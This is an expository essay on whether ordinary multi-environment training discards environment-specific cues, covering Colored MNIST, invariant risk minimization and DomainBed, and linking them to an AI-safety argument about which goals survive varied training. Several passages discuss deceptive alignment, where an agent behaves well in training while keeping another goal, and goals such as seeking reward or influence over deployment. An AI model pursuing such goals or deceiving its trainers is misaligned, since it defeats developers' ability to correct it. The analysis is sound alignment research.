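# Does standard training on many environments discard environment-specific cues?

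## What is the claim, and what would it mean for a cue to be discarded?

Domain generalization is a branch of machine learning in which systems train on data from several sources and must then work on data from a new source. Each source has its own regularities. A learning system has no direct way to tell which of them will hold elsewhere, and it often learns both those that will and those that won't.

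Some arguments about advanced AI rest on the claim that a system trained on many different tasks, or on tasks that keep changing, will lose goals that are rewarded in only some of them and keep goals that are rewarded in all. If so, one could predict much of what the system will pursue from what its training always rewarded. Research on classifiers gives some reason for doubt. On standard benchmarks, ordinary training on several sources does about as well as methods designed to find regularities common to all of them, but the resulting classifiers still use regularities that hold in only some sources. How much this weakens the claim about goals depends on the claim's individual steps and on what "lose" means, since a network can stop acting on a cue while retaining information about it.

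### Cows, camels and grass

The standard example is a cow in an unusual place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that an image-recognition system labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for a cow at the seaside it listed water, beach and seashore, and no cow. Networks may also detect animals that aren't there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, detecting grass is an easy and usually successful way to find cows.

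*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment about this failure. A classifier is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs from two countries. In the first country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the second, 90% do. Each country is an *environment* (many papers say "domain"), a source of training data or tasks with its own statistical regularities.

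Suppose each country has as many camels as cows. In the first country, 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels stand on grass. In the second, 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels do. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. It averages 85%, which is a good score for a rule that uses only the background. In a third country, where 10% of the cows and 90% of the camels stand on grass, the same rule is right only 10% of the time.

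Grass here is an *environment-specific cue*: a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. The literature often says "spurious feature", which makes the correlation sound like an illusion. It is perfectly real, just local. An *invariant feature* is one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. For a feature $\Phi$ of the input $X$ and a label $Y$, the condition that Arjovsky and colleagues use comes to

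$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$, and every value $h$ that the feature takes in both. Grass fails the condition, since a photograph with grass in it shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The shape of the animal presumably passes.

Standard training does not check for any of this. Known technically as *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), it pools all the photographs and looks for the classifier with the lowest average error. With equally many photographs from each of $m$ environments, that means minimizing $\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the average error of classifier $f$ in environment $e$. The pooled photographs are not labelled by country. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the habit of shuffling data because it hides the variation between sources,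 which would show that grass is unreliable.

In *pooled training*, each update to the network averages over data from many environments. In *sequential training*, each update or stage uses one environment before training moves to another. A *curriculum* is a rule, fixed or automatic, for choosing which environments the learner trains on and when. Training may produce a *conditional rule*, which first identifies the environment and then uses the cue that works there. Such a rule could rely on grass in the first two countries but not in the third. At test time, a *correlation shift* changes a cue's relation to the label, for example by reversing it, as the third country does. A *diversity shift* presents inputs that look new, such as infrared photographs taken at night, without making any training cue misleading. A classifier that relies heavily on grass could do well under a diversity shift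 and very badly under a correlation shift.

The same vocabulary applies to agents, systems that choose actions and learn from reward. Reward takes the place of the label, and a *proxy*, a goal that is merely correlated with reward, takes the place of the cue. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent walked past it towards the corner. If such a maze had appeared in training, it would have been a *disambiguating level*, an episode in which the intended goal and a proxy for it require different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that more varied training may help an agent tell the two apart.

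### The invariance argument

The *invariance argument* is the claim that varied or shifting training leaves a system with only those goals that earn reward in every environment. The essay *in defense of wrapper minds*, published on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the case more explicitly than most. It defends the idea that strong training tends to produce a "wrapper mind", an agent whose whole problem-solving ability serves one fixed goal. The argument has the following steps, including the fifth, which usually goes unstated.

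1. Training strengthens whatever inside a system produced well-rewarded behaviour and weakens whatever produced poorly rewarded behaviour.
2. Any goal that merely goes along with reward comes apart from it in at least one possible environment.
3. Varied or shifting training includes such an environment for every goal of this sort, and visits it often enough to matter.
4. In that environment the goal costs the system reward, so training weakens the goal, and does so more strongly the more it cost.
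5. The system has no cheaper way out, such as keeping the goal and suspending it only where it costs reward, and later training does not bring the goal back.
6. After enough training, therefore, only goals that earn reward in every environment are left.

Step 1 roughly describes reinforcement learning. Step 2 also looks safe, because it is only about possible environments. Step 3 is a much stronger claim, because it is about the actual ones. Kokotajlo considers a version of the argument in which the surviving goal is reward itself, and lists ways it could fail. Grading might be accurate enough that following the developers' written rules never conflicts with scoring well in training. Some simple proxy might track reward perfectly, as "move up and to the right" does in certain video games. Or a goal might conflict with reward so rarely that a finite training run never removes it.

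A critic replying to *in defense of wrapper minds* complained that step 3 makes the argument circular, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying the environments were not diverse enough. The complaint is fair if "sufficiently diverse" is left undefined. It no longer holds once someone states in advance which conflicts the training contains and how often they occur, as any experiment on the question must.

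Step 4 assumes that a low score changes the system's goals, but a low score only shows that something in the system should change. As noted in the same discussion, the new information might change the system's picture of the world and leave its goals as they were. An agent that understands what its trainers reward but wants something else can behave well throughout training for its own reasons, so training never corrects its goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call this deceptive alignment in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, and argue that training could even reinforce the unwanted goal, because that goal motivates the good behaviour.

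Most of the trouble is in step 5. Critics of the essay pointed out that a patchwork of narrow drives that together win every training level would receive no correction, because it already scores as well as possible. The essay's defender answered that a rich enough training environment would demand more separate heuristics than an agent's memory can hold, so training would have to build some general machinery for producing new heuristics and point it at reward. The critics replied that narrow drives could use such machinery as a tool when needed, without the machinery taking control. Neither side had an experiment to settle the matter, which depends on how much capacity an agent needs to keep many local rules. Kokotajlo and two fellow forecasters evidently think an agent can keep that many. They put the chance that "if-else" goals (one goal in some contexts, another elsewhere) would feature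 prominently in their scenario's advanced system at 80% to 90%, figures they acknowledge are guesses.

The other half of step 5, that a weakened goal stays weak, matters most when the environments come one after another. One critic suggested that constant randomization might push an agent back and forth, so that no stable goal forms. The essay's overall claim is weaker than its boldest sentences. It describes a pressure towards the goal that reward measures, but the process under that pressure depends on its own history and may stop halfway, as the author thinks it did in humans.

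Ngo and colleagues use a still weaker premise, a heuristic that, all else equal, a policy (the rule by which an agent picks actions) is more likely to learn goals that are "more consistently correlated with reward". This ranks goals by consistency but does not imply that the less consistent ones are eliminated. They expect training on a wider range of tasks to reduce many of the accidental correlations between reward and features of the environment, though some might remain. An endnote adds that the correlation need not even be perfect, because a policy could learn a mostly reliable goal together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it fails. Step 5 has to exclude exactly this kind of conditional rule.

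The behavioral selection model predicts an AI's motives by asking which of them lead to behaviour that training reinforces. It supports a similar conclusion without requiring training to penalize local motives. Suppose a system has acquired many narrow motives, each suited to one kind of task, and now meets a new kind. None of its narrow motives fits, but it may well know which actions would score highly. Training then strengthens whichever existing motives led it to take those actions, and these will tend to be broad ones, such as wanting a high score. This repeats in each new environment, so broad motives are reinforced in more environments than narrow ones. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives this as one reason why a single all-purpose goal might become dominant. The toy model in *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward*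 formalizes the idea, provided that what training changes in one environment carries over to others.

Under the same framework, however, new environments need not bring new kinds of reward. If developers grade everything with a few methods, such as automated tests for code and one fixed model that rates answers, then a system with one motive per method could score as highly as any other. A thousand more tasks graded in the same ways would put no pressure on it to become more general. So the number of environments matters less than how many different ways of earning reward they contain, and whether new ways keep arriving, as they do in the training setup that Kokotajlo imagines.

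### "Invariant" does not mean "intended"

Even if every step held, the surviving goals might not be good. A feature is invariant only relative to a set of environments, in this case the ones in training. If the farmers in both countries put a yellow tag in every cow's ear, the tag is as invariant as the cow. Arjovsky and colleagues note in their worked example that a predictor that uses no features is also invariant, and nearly useless.

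Ngo and colleagues explain how goals that nobody wanted could correlate with reward very consistently. Human supervisors may hold the same false beliefs across many tasks, in which case a system gets more reward for being convincing than for being truthful. A system may also come to aim at the feedback mechanism itself, for instance at the number its supervisor records, which correlates with reward on every task. Other correlations are accidental but extremely widespread. Many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. Redwood Research also lists worrying candidates for goals that fit every context, including wanting reward for the current episode, wanting influence over how the deployed system behaves, and wanting some long-term outcome while cooperating with training in order to reach it.

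Worse, where reward is flawed, the intended goal is itself an environment-specific cue. For example, developers may want working software but train an AI on a few tasks whose automated tests contain mistakes. On those tasks, correct code fails and code written to satisfy the faulty tests passes. By steps 3 and 4, training should then weaken the motive to write correct code just as it weakens any proxy. Kokotajlo raises this as the first objection to the hope that an AI will adopt its developers' written rules as its goals. Anyone who fully accepts the invariance argument has reason to be alarmed by it, unless the reward is right in every environment.

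### Three senses of "discarded"

Suppose someone trains the cow classifier on photographs from more and more countries and reports that it has discarded grass. This could mean that grass no longer affects its answers on familiar data. To check, one can compare its error rates on cows standing on grass and cows standing elsewhere, using new photographs from the training countries. If the rates match, grass seems to make no difference. But most familiar photographs show the animal clearly, which may be enough to determine the answer regardless of the background. Grass might still change the answer when the animal is half hidden behind a dune.

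The report could also mean that grass no longer affects the answer when it conflicts with the animal's shape. The right test for that is a correlation shift, with cows on sand and camels on lawns. A classifier can pass this test and still use grass on familiar data, for instance when a photograph is too dark to show the animal's shape. So neither of these first two findings implies the other.

The report could instead mean that the network no longer represents grass at all. Researchers test for this by freezing the network, recording its activations and training a small classifier, often a single linear layer, to predict the cue from them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this with networks that had learned to classify images by shape, colour or texture while the other two features varied independently of the label. Training made the irrelevant features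 harder to decode, but they could still be decoded at above-chance rates. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, similarly found that language models encode linguistic properties their task does not require, even properties the experimenters had distributed through the data as random noise.

A network can also represent a feature without relying on it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks that rely on a spurious feature often still hold a good representation of the feature they should have used. Retraining only the final layer can therefore shift a network's reliance from one feature to the other. This changes how much the spurious attribute contributes to the output, but the attribute stays in the network and, as *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational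 Associations* (2024) points out, is no harder to decode.

The invariance argument requires the sense of "discarded" that concerns behaviour when the cue and the goal conflict. Having no effect on familiar data would be too weak a condition, because a goal and its proxy can produce identical behaviour there. In the training mazes, an agent that wants cheese and an agent that wants the corner both head for the top right. Erasure would be more than the argument requires, because an agent that manages a budget has to represent money even if it doesn't pursue it. Erasure would still be useful, since a small change to the final layer cannot bring back a cue that the network no longer represents.

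Step 4 covers only conflicts that occurred in training, and a conditional rule can handle all of them. The classifier in the example relies on grass in two countries but not in the third. If it is shown a photograph from a fourth country, its answer will depend on which of the three the picture resembles. Claims about what an advanced system will pursue after training concern new cases like this one. For those claims, a goal counts as discarded only if it also fails to steer behaviour in conflicts the system has never encountered.

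## What does minimizing average error do with a cue whose reliability varies?

According to step 4 of the invariance argument, training weakens a goal in any environment where the goal reduces reward. But pooled training averages over environments, so how much the learner relies on a cue depends on the balance between its gains in some environments and its losses in others.

The formula for ERM given earlier weights all environments equally. When environment $e$ supplies a share $w_e$ of the training data, the objective is a weighted average of the errors $R^e(f)$, which Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, write as

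$$\sum_e w_e R^e(f), \qquad \sum_e w_e = 1.$$

An environment's error is an average over examples, so this sum equals the error of $f$ on one large dataset in which a fraction $w_e$ of the examples comes from environment $e$. The best classifier for that dataset bases its prediction for each input on how often each label occurs with that input in the whole dataset. The environment an example came from makes no difference to the prediction unless it can be inferred from the input.

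ERM therefore gives no advantage to a cue for being equally reliable in every environment. Across two equally large environments, a cue that is right 85% of the time in both has the same average reliability as one that is right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, or 100% in one and 70% in the other. If nothing else differs, these three cases produce the same pooled data, so ERM has the same best solution in each.

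### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small task around this weakness using MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They sorted the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and then flipped the class label of a random quarter of the images. Nobody can predict those flips from the picture, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in a third, which they kept for testing.

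In the two training environments together, colour is right 85% of the time. Consider 2,000 training images, half from each environment. In 1,350 of them, colour and shape point to the same class, and that class is the correct label in 1,275. In the other 650 they conflict. The label matches the colour in 425 of these and the shape in 225, so it matches the colour with probability

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.85 \times 0.25 + 0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 0.65.$$

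The best pooled rule therefore follows colour whenever the two conflict, which makes it a rule about colour alone. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach the same solution by reducing each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The rule scores 85% in training and 10% in the reversed environment, where a rule based on shape would still score 75%. (The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained did slightly better there, at about 17%.)

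No fault in the optimization is involved. A rule that ignored colour would have a higher average error on the data ERM was given.

### How much contrary data does it take?

Suppose the training data also include some reversed images. On an ordinary image, following colour instead of shape raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, from 75% to 85%. On a reversed image, it lowers that chance by 65 points, from 75% to 10%. If reversed images make up a fraction $q$ of the data, the two cues are equally accurate on average when $10(1-q) = 65q$, which gives $q = 2/15$, or about 13%.

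The same threshold follows from colour's overall reliability, which is $0.85 - 0.75q$. When colour and shape disagree, the prediction follows colour as long as this reliability exceeds shape's 0.75. Colour keeps some predictive value until its reliability falls to chance, 0.5, which happens when the reversed share reaches $7/15$, or about 47%.

| Reversed share of training data | How often colour is right overall | How often the label matches colour in a conflict | Best rule's accuracy on reversed images |
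|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| 10% | 77.5% | 53% | 10% |
| 13.3% | 75% | 50% | tie between the two rules |
| 20% | 70% | 44% | 75% |
| 33.3% | 60% | 33% | 75% |
| 46.7% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

Accuracy on reversed images jumps from 10% to 75% at the first threshold, although colour's value as evidence declines smoothly throughout. Between the two thresholds, the best rule follows shape whenever colour conflicts with a clearly legible digit, but it still uses colour. In the row with one third reversed images, which corresponds to pooling all three original environments equally, the label matches a clearly legible digit's class 82% of the time when colour agrees with the digit and 67% of the time when it disagrees. A scrawl that could equally be a 4 or a 9 might belong to either class, so the best guess for that image follows colour.

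In a second example from Kamath and colleagues, shape is right 90% of the time, and colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The best pooled classifier follows shape whenever the two cues conflict, so its accuracy is 90% everywhere, even where colour is right only 10% of the time. A correlation-shift test that measures only accuracy would therefore miss the classifier's use of colour, which affects its confidence. It gives its answer a probability of 97% when colour agrees with shape and 72% when colour disagrees. In the reversed environment, where colour is right 10% of the time, the classifier is right on only half the images where the cues agree, but it still gives those answers a probability of 97%. Its squared error in that environment is 0.28, up from about 0.15 in training, while a classifier that ignores colour stays at 0.18.

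Raising the share of reversed images above 47% makes colour informative again, in the opposite direction. At 60%, colour matches the label 40% of the time, so the best rule treats it as weak evidence for the other class. The best pooled rule ignores colour only when the share is very close to 47%, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

These thresholds describe the best possible rule given unlimited data, and real networks can still rely on a cue when that rule would not. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, extended Colored MNIST to 101 environments, with colour's reliability running from 0% to 100%. Their training sets had three, four or five environments of 80% to 90% reliability for every environment of 10% to 20%. By the calculation above, colour is then right about 66% to 73% of the time overall, which is less than shape's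 75%, so the best pooled rule follows shape and is wrong 25% of the time in every environment. Yet in the worst of the 101 environments, ERM did much worse than the best algorithm tested, so it evidently still followed colour in many cases where colour and shape disagreed. This is hardly surprising at 73%, where a network that misreads a few digits could predict better from colour, but at 66% shape is clearly more reliable.

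Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, offer a partial explanation. They study linear classifiers with far more parameters than training examples, which can fit any training set by memorizing the exceptions to whatever rule they use. Gradient descent tends to settle on the classifier with the smallest weights. An easy cue needs smaller weights than a complicated shape, but a classifier that relies on the cue has more exceptions to memorize. In their setting the number of extra exceptions is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is how often the cue matches the true label, and $\eta$ is the share of labels then flipped at random. With 1,000 examples and a cue that is right 85% of the time, there are 150 extra exceptions if no labels are flipped and 75 if a quarter are. Random label errors therefore reduce the extra memorization that relying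 on the cue requires. This result applies only loosely to Colored MNIST, where the colour follows the label after flipping, so the flips make only shape less reliable.

### Cues that vary in strength

Colour in Colored MNIST is either right or wrong. Many cues also vary in size, and for these variation does have an effect of its own. Suppose the label $Y$ is a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cue in environment $e$ is

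$$X = s_e Y + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is independent of $Y$ and has variance $\sigma^2$. The strength $s_e$ differs between environments and may be negative. Pooled least-squares regression looks for the single weight $b$ that minimizes the average of $(Y - bX)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[XY]/\mathbb{E}[X^2]$, and since $XY$ averages $s_e$ and $X^2$ averages $s_e^2 + \sigma^2$ within each environment,

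$$b = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2] + \sigma^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s) + \sigma^2},$$

where the averages of $s$ run over environments. Variation in strength enters only through $\mathrm{Var}(s)$, in the same place as the noise. An unsteady cue gets the same weight as a steady cue with more noise.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and two equally large environments, the weight is 1/2 if the strength is 1 in both. It falls to 1/3 with strengths of 2 and 0, and to 1/6 with strengths of 3 and −1. In the last case, the cue still has a positive weight even though it points the wrong way in half of the data. The weight is zero only if the strengths sum to zero, as 1 and −1 do.

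Variation made no difference to colour because, with colour and label coded as +1 and −1, $X^2$ is always 1 and the denominator cannot grow. The weight is 0.7 whether colour matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, or 85% in both.

### What the other features leave unexplained

A cue usually occurs alongside other features. Fan and colleagues analyse regressions in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others are correlated with the part of the label that those invariant features don't explain. They prove that pooled regression recovers the true coefficients only if these correlations cancel when averaged over the environments. Otherwise, more data from the same environments doesn't help, because the estimates converge to the wrong coefficients.

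Their two-feature example extends to a useful formula. Suppose an invariant feature leaves a share $v$ of the label's variance unexplained, and the learner can use it together with the cue. The cue's weight becomes

$$b_{\text{cue}} = \frac{v\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{v\,\mathbb{E}[s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s) + \sigma^2}.$$

With $v = 1/2$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a steady strength of 1, the cue gets a weight of 1/3. Strengths of 2 and 0 reduce the weight to 1/5. The cue still gets no weight if its average strength is zero. It now also gets none if the invariant feature explains the label completely, because $v$ is then zero and the cue adds nothing, however well it predicts the label on its own. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues similarly concede that ERM can find an invariant solution when some rule makes no errors in any environment, though it would need data from many environments.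 Colored MNIST excludes this case by design, since a quarter of its labels contradict the digit.

Experiments on text are consistent with this. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the outputs of DistilBERT, a small language model that they kept fixed. In one experiment, they flipped a fifth of the labels and then inserted a marker word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. With ERM, accuracy was about 81% on familiar data, but when the marker always pointed to the wrong class, it fell to 11.7% on book reviews, 14.7% on film plots and 41.7% on news articles.

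Another of their experiments used a naturally occurring cue, gender. The task was to use short biographies to tell two professions apart, and the person's gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. They then reversed the association completely. ERM averaged 28.3% on the five pairs of professions closest in meaning and 58.4% on the five most distant pairs. It scored 8.4% on attorneys and paralegals and 77.3% on rappers and paralegals. Gender was about equally reliable for every pair, so the scores very likely differed because the rest of the biography distinguished some pairs better than others.

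### When do more environments help?

If colour predicts the label correctly 80% to 90% of the time in every training environment, it does so in any mixture of them, however many there are, because an average lies between its lowest and highest terms. Colour therefore remains more reliable than shape, and adding more such environments doesn't change that. With pooled training, more environments help only if they lower the cue's average usefulness or make some other feature so informative that the cue adds little.

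Reweighting the environments does not solve this problem. One popular alternative to ERM minimizes the error in the worst environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard mathematical conditions, its solution also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors, so it has the same problem. Hwang and colleagues point out that when colour is right 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, a classifier that uses only colour scores 80% in its worst environment, whereas one that uses only shape scores 75%.

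A reversed environment helps if it makes up a large enough share of training. Among environments of equal size, one reversed environment in seven is enough to stop the best rule from following colour when the cues conflict, but one in eight is not. With one in a hundred, colour is still right 84% of the time overall, and the best rule still fails in the reversed environment. These figures give a threshold for step 3 of the invariance argument, which requires training to visit the conflicting environment "often enough to matter". A proxy's small gains in most environments can outweigh a very large loss in a rare one, at least when each update averages over all the environments.

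Methods that keep the environments separate can use information that pooling discards. Grunenwald and colleagues held the marker word's average reliability at 85% and widened the gap between the two environments, for instance to 75% and 95%. This leaves the pooled data unchanged, so the wider gap doesn't help ERM. Invariant risk minimization, which penalizes a classifier that could improve by adjusting to each environment, tended to do better as the gap grew. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a matching result for such methods. In one setting they analyse, doubling the difference between environments cuts the data needed to a quarter, while spreading the same amount of data over more environments doesn't reduce the total needed.

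With ordinary training, adding data from another source can even do harm. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, merging their X-rays makes any mark that identifies the hospital a cue for pneumonia, though it wasn't one at either hospital alone. *When More is Less* (2023) measures the effect of adding another dataset when training disease classifiers, across 27 combinations of original dataset and disease. Each added dataset lowered accuracy on the worst-served group in at least a third of the cases, and one did so in 59%. Balancing the data reduced that 59% to 22%, but every added dataset still did harm in at least a tenth of the cases.

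## Why does plain training match methods designed to find invariances?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight methods that keep their training environments apart. None beat ERM by more than a point on average in new environments, even though they use information that ERM discards. Perhaps ordinary training already finds what the environments have in common. It could also be that none of the methods finds it, or that most of the tests don't require it.

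### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside their cows and camels, treats a network as two parts. One part, $\Phi$, turns an image into features, and the other, $w$, turns the features into a prediction. ERM only requires a low average error. IRM adds the condition that, given the features, the same $w$ must be the best possible choice in each training environment taken by itself:

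$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Colour in Colored MNIST fails this condition. The best classifier for the environment where colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time relies on colour more than the best classifier for the 80% environment.

Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for each environment at every step. The practical version replaces it with a penalty. It fixes $w$ at 1, as a number that multiplies the network's output, and measures how much each environment's error would change if that number moved slightly:

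$$\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\sum_e\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2.$$

Suppose colour and label are both coded as +1 and −1, and error means squared error. The best pooled rule that uses only colour multiplies it by 0.7. The best multiplier would be 0.8 for the 90% environment alone and 0.6 for the 80% environment alone, so the gradient at 0.7 is −0.14 in the first and +0.14 in the second. These gradients average to zero, which is why ERM settles on 0.7, but the penalty uses their squares, which don't cancel. The best rule that uses only shape multiplies it by 0.5 in both environments and has no penalty.

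But the penalty averages only about 0.02 per environment, while the colour rule's squared error is 0.51 and the shape rule's is 0.75. So the shape rule has the lower total only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 12. Much of the disagreement about IRM's merits is about how to choose $\lambda$.

Other methods target other kinds of invariance. GroupDRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors. CORAL, MMD and DANN push the network towards features that have the same distribution in every environment. CORAL does this by matching the features' means and covariances. MLDG trains the network to adapt from some environments to others, and Mixup blends images from different environments together with their labels. Matching distributions is a different aim from IRM's. Red and green are about equally common in every environment of Colored MNIST, so matching only how common each colour is doesn't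 push the network to drop colour.

### DomainBed

Earlier researchers had tested their methods with different datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed, to remove those differences. It had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM. One dataset, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Another, Terra Incognita, has wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. For each dataset, they trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out, then repeated this for every environment. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm's hyperparameters, the quantities such as $\lambda$ or the learning rate that training doesn't determine. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

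It isn't obvious which of the 20 settings to keep when the test environment is hidden. DomainBed compares three ways of choosing. The simplest keeps the network that is most accurate on held-out images from the training environments. The second, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, trains without each training environment in turn and keeps the settings that did best on the omitted ones. The third uses images from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and reject it as a benchmark, but it helps show whether a method can produce a good network at all.

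| Images used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Omitted training environments | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

These are averages over the seven datasets. Most of IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

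ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets where the study compared them. On PACS it reached 85.7%, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the gain came from a larger network, more varied image distortions during training and careful tuning. They note that rival methods might benefit from the same changes, so the result doesn't refute earlier work. The conference version of the study (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) added five more algorithms, and still no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point.

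Results on medical data were similar. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared eight algorithms on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. On the X-rays, no method consistently improved much on ERM. When the researchers added an artificial cue to the intensive-care data, a few methods did slightly better than ERM, but only if the cue was strongly correlated with the label.

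### What an average of 52% conceals

All nine algorithms score about 52% on Colored MNIST when their settings are chosen using the training environments. That score is an average over three very different tasks, and the averaging rule from the previous section predicts it well.

When the 90% environment is hidden, the network trains on the 80% and 10% environments, where colour predicts the label correctly 45% of the time overall. Shape does so 75% of the time, so the best pooled rule follows shape and scores 75% in the hidden environment. The best rule also follows shape and scores 75% when the 80% environment is hidden, because colour is then correct half the time in training. When the 10% environment is hidden, the training data are the original pair, so the best pooled rule follows colour and scores 10%. The average of the three scores is 53.3%.

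| Hidden environment | Best pooled rule | ERM | IRM | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour right 90% | 75% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Colour right 80% | 75% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| Colour right 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | 53.3% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In the first two rows, the training data includes the reversed environment, and ERM alone comes within about two points of the best possible score. Only the third row requires a method like IRM, and there every algorithm scores between 10.0% and 10.5% when settings are chosen using held-out images from the training environments. The average across rows mixes this unsolved case with the two that ERM already solves.

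IRM's 65.2% shows that its penalty can produce a network that mostly ignores colour. But the ordinary selection procedure rejects that network because, like ERM, it favours the best average performance on the training environments. On held-out images from those environments, a colour rule scores 85% and a shape rule 75%, so choosing hyperparameters by accuracy means choosing a $\lambda$ too small to matter.

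Leave-one-domain-out selection hardly helps in the reversed environment, where the best score is 22.8% (MMD), and it makes results much worse in the two easy cases. When the 90% environment is hidden, for example, a network that trains on the 80% environment and learns colour does very badly in the 10% environment, and vice versa, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores 50% in both. The procedure therefore favours settings under which networks barely learn, which is probably why ERM drops from about 73% to about 46% on each of the first two rows.

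The oracle makes IRM look better than it would be in practice, because anyone with labelled images from the reversed environment could train on them. If they made up even a modest share of the training data, the best pooled rule would no longer follow colour. But the oracle does separate methods that could have solved the problem from methods that couldn't. Even with the oracle, CORAL and DANN reach only about 29% accuracy in the reversed environment, slightly less than ERM.

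### Most of the tests never reverse a cue

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where changing the environment changes the relation between image and label. In the other six, the change probably affects only what the images look like. For example, a sketch of a giraffe is still labeled as a giraffe.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) turned this difference into a measurement in *OoD-Bench*. They consider the features $z$ that don't determine the label, with frequency $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in the test environment. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then diversity shift and correlation shift are

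$$D_{\text{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. When the 10% environment of Colored MNIST is held out for testing, red and green are equally common in training and in the test, so the diversity shift for colour is 0. The probability that the label matches the colour falls from 0.85 in training to 0.10 in the test, so the correlation shift is 0.75. Pencil strokes that never occur in the training photographs would count entirely towards diversity shift.

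Nobody can observe these features directly in a real dataset, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples and use the features it learns as a stand-in. By this estimate, most datasets have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, all part of DomainBed, have mainly diversity shift, whereas Colored MNIST has mainly correlation shift. On four datasets with mainly diversity shift, ERM averaged 70.5% accuracy and the best of 15 rival methods averaged 71.1%. Most of the methods beat ERM on only one kind of dataset or on neither.

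DomainBed's overall average therefore depends mostly on tests in which relying on a local cue lowers accuracy only slightly. A tie on such tests could equally mean that ERM learned to recognize the giraffe by its shape or that all the methods rely on the same mixture of shape, texture and background.

### The same pictures with a reversed cue

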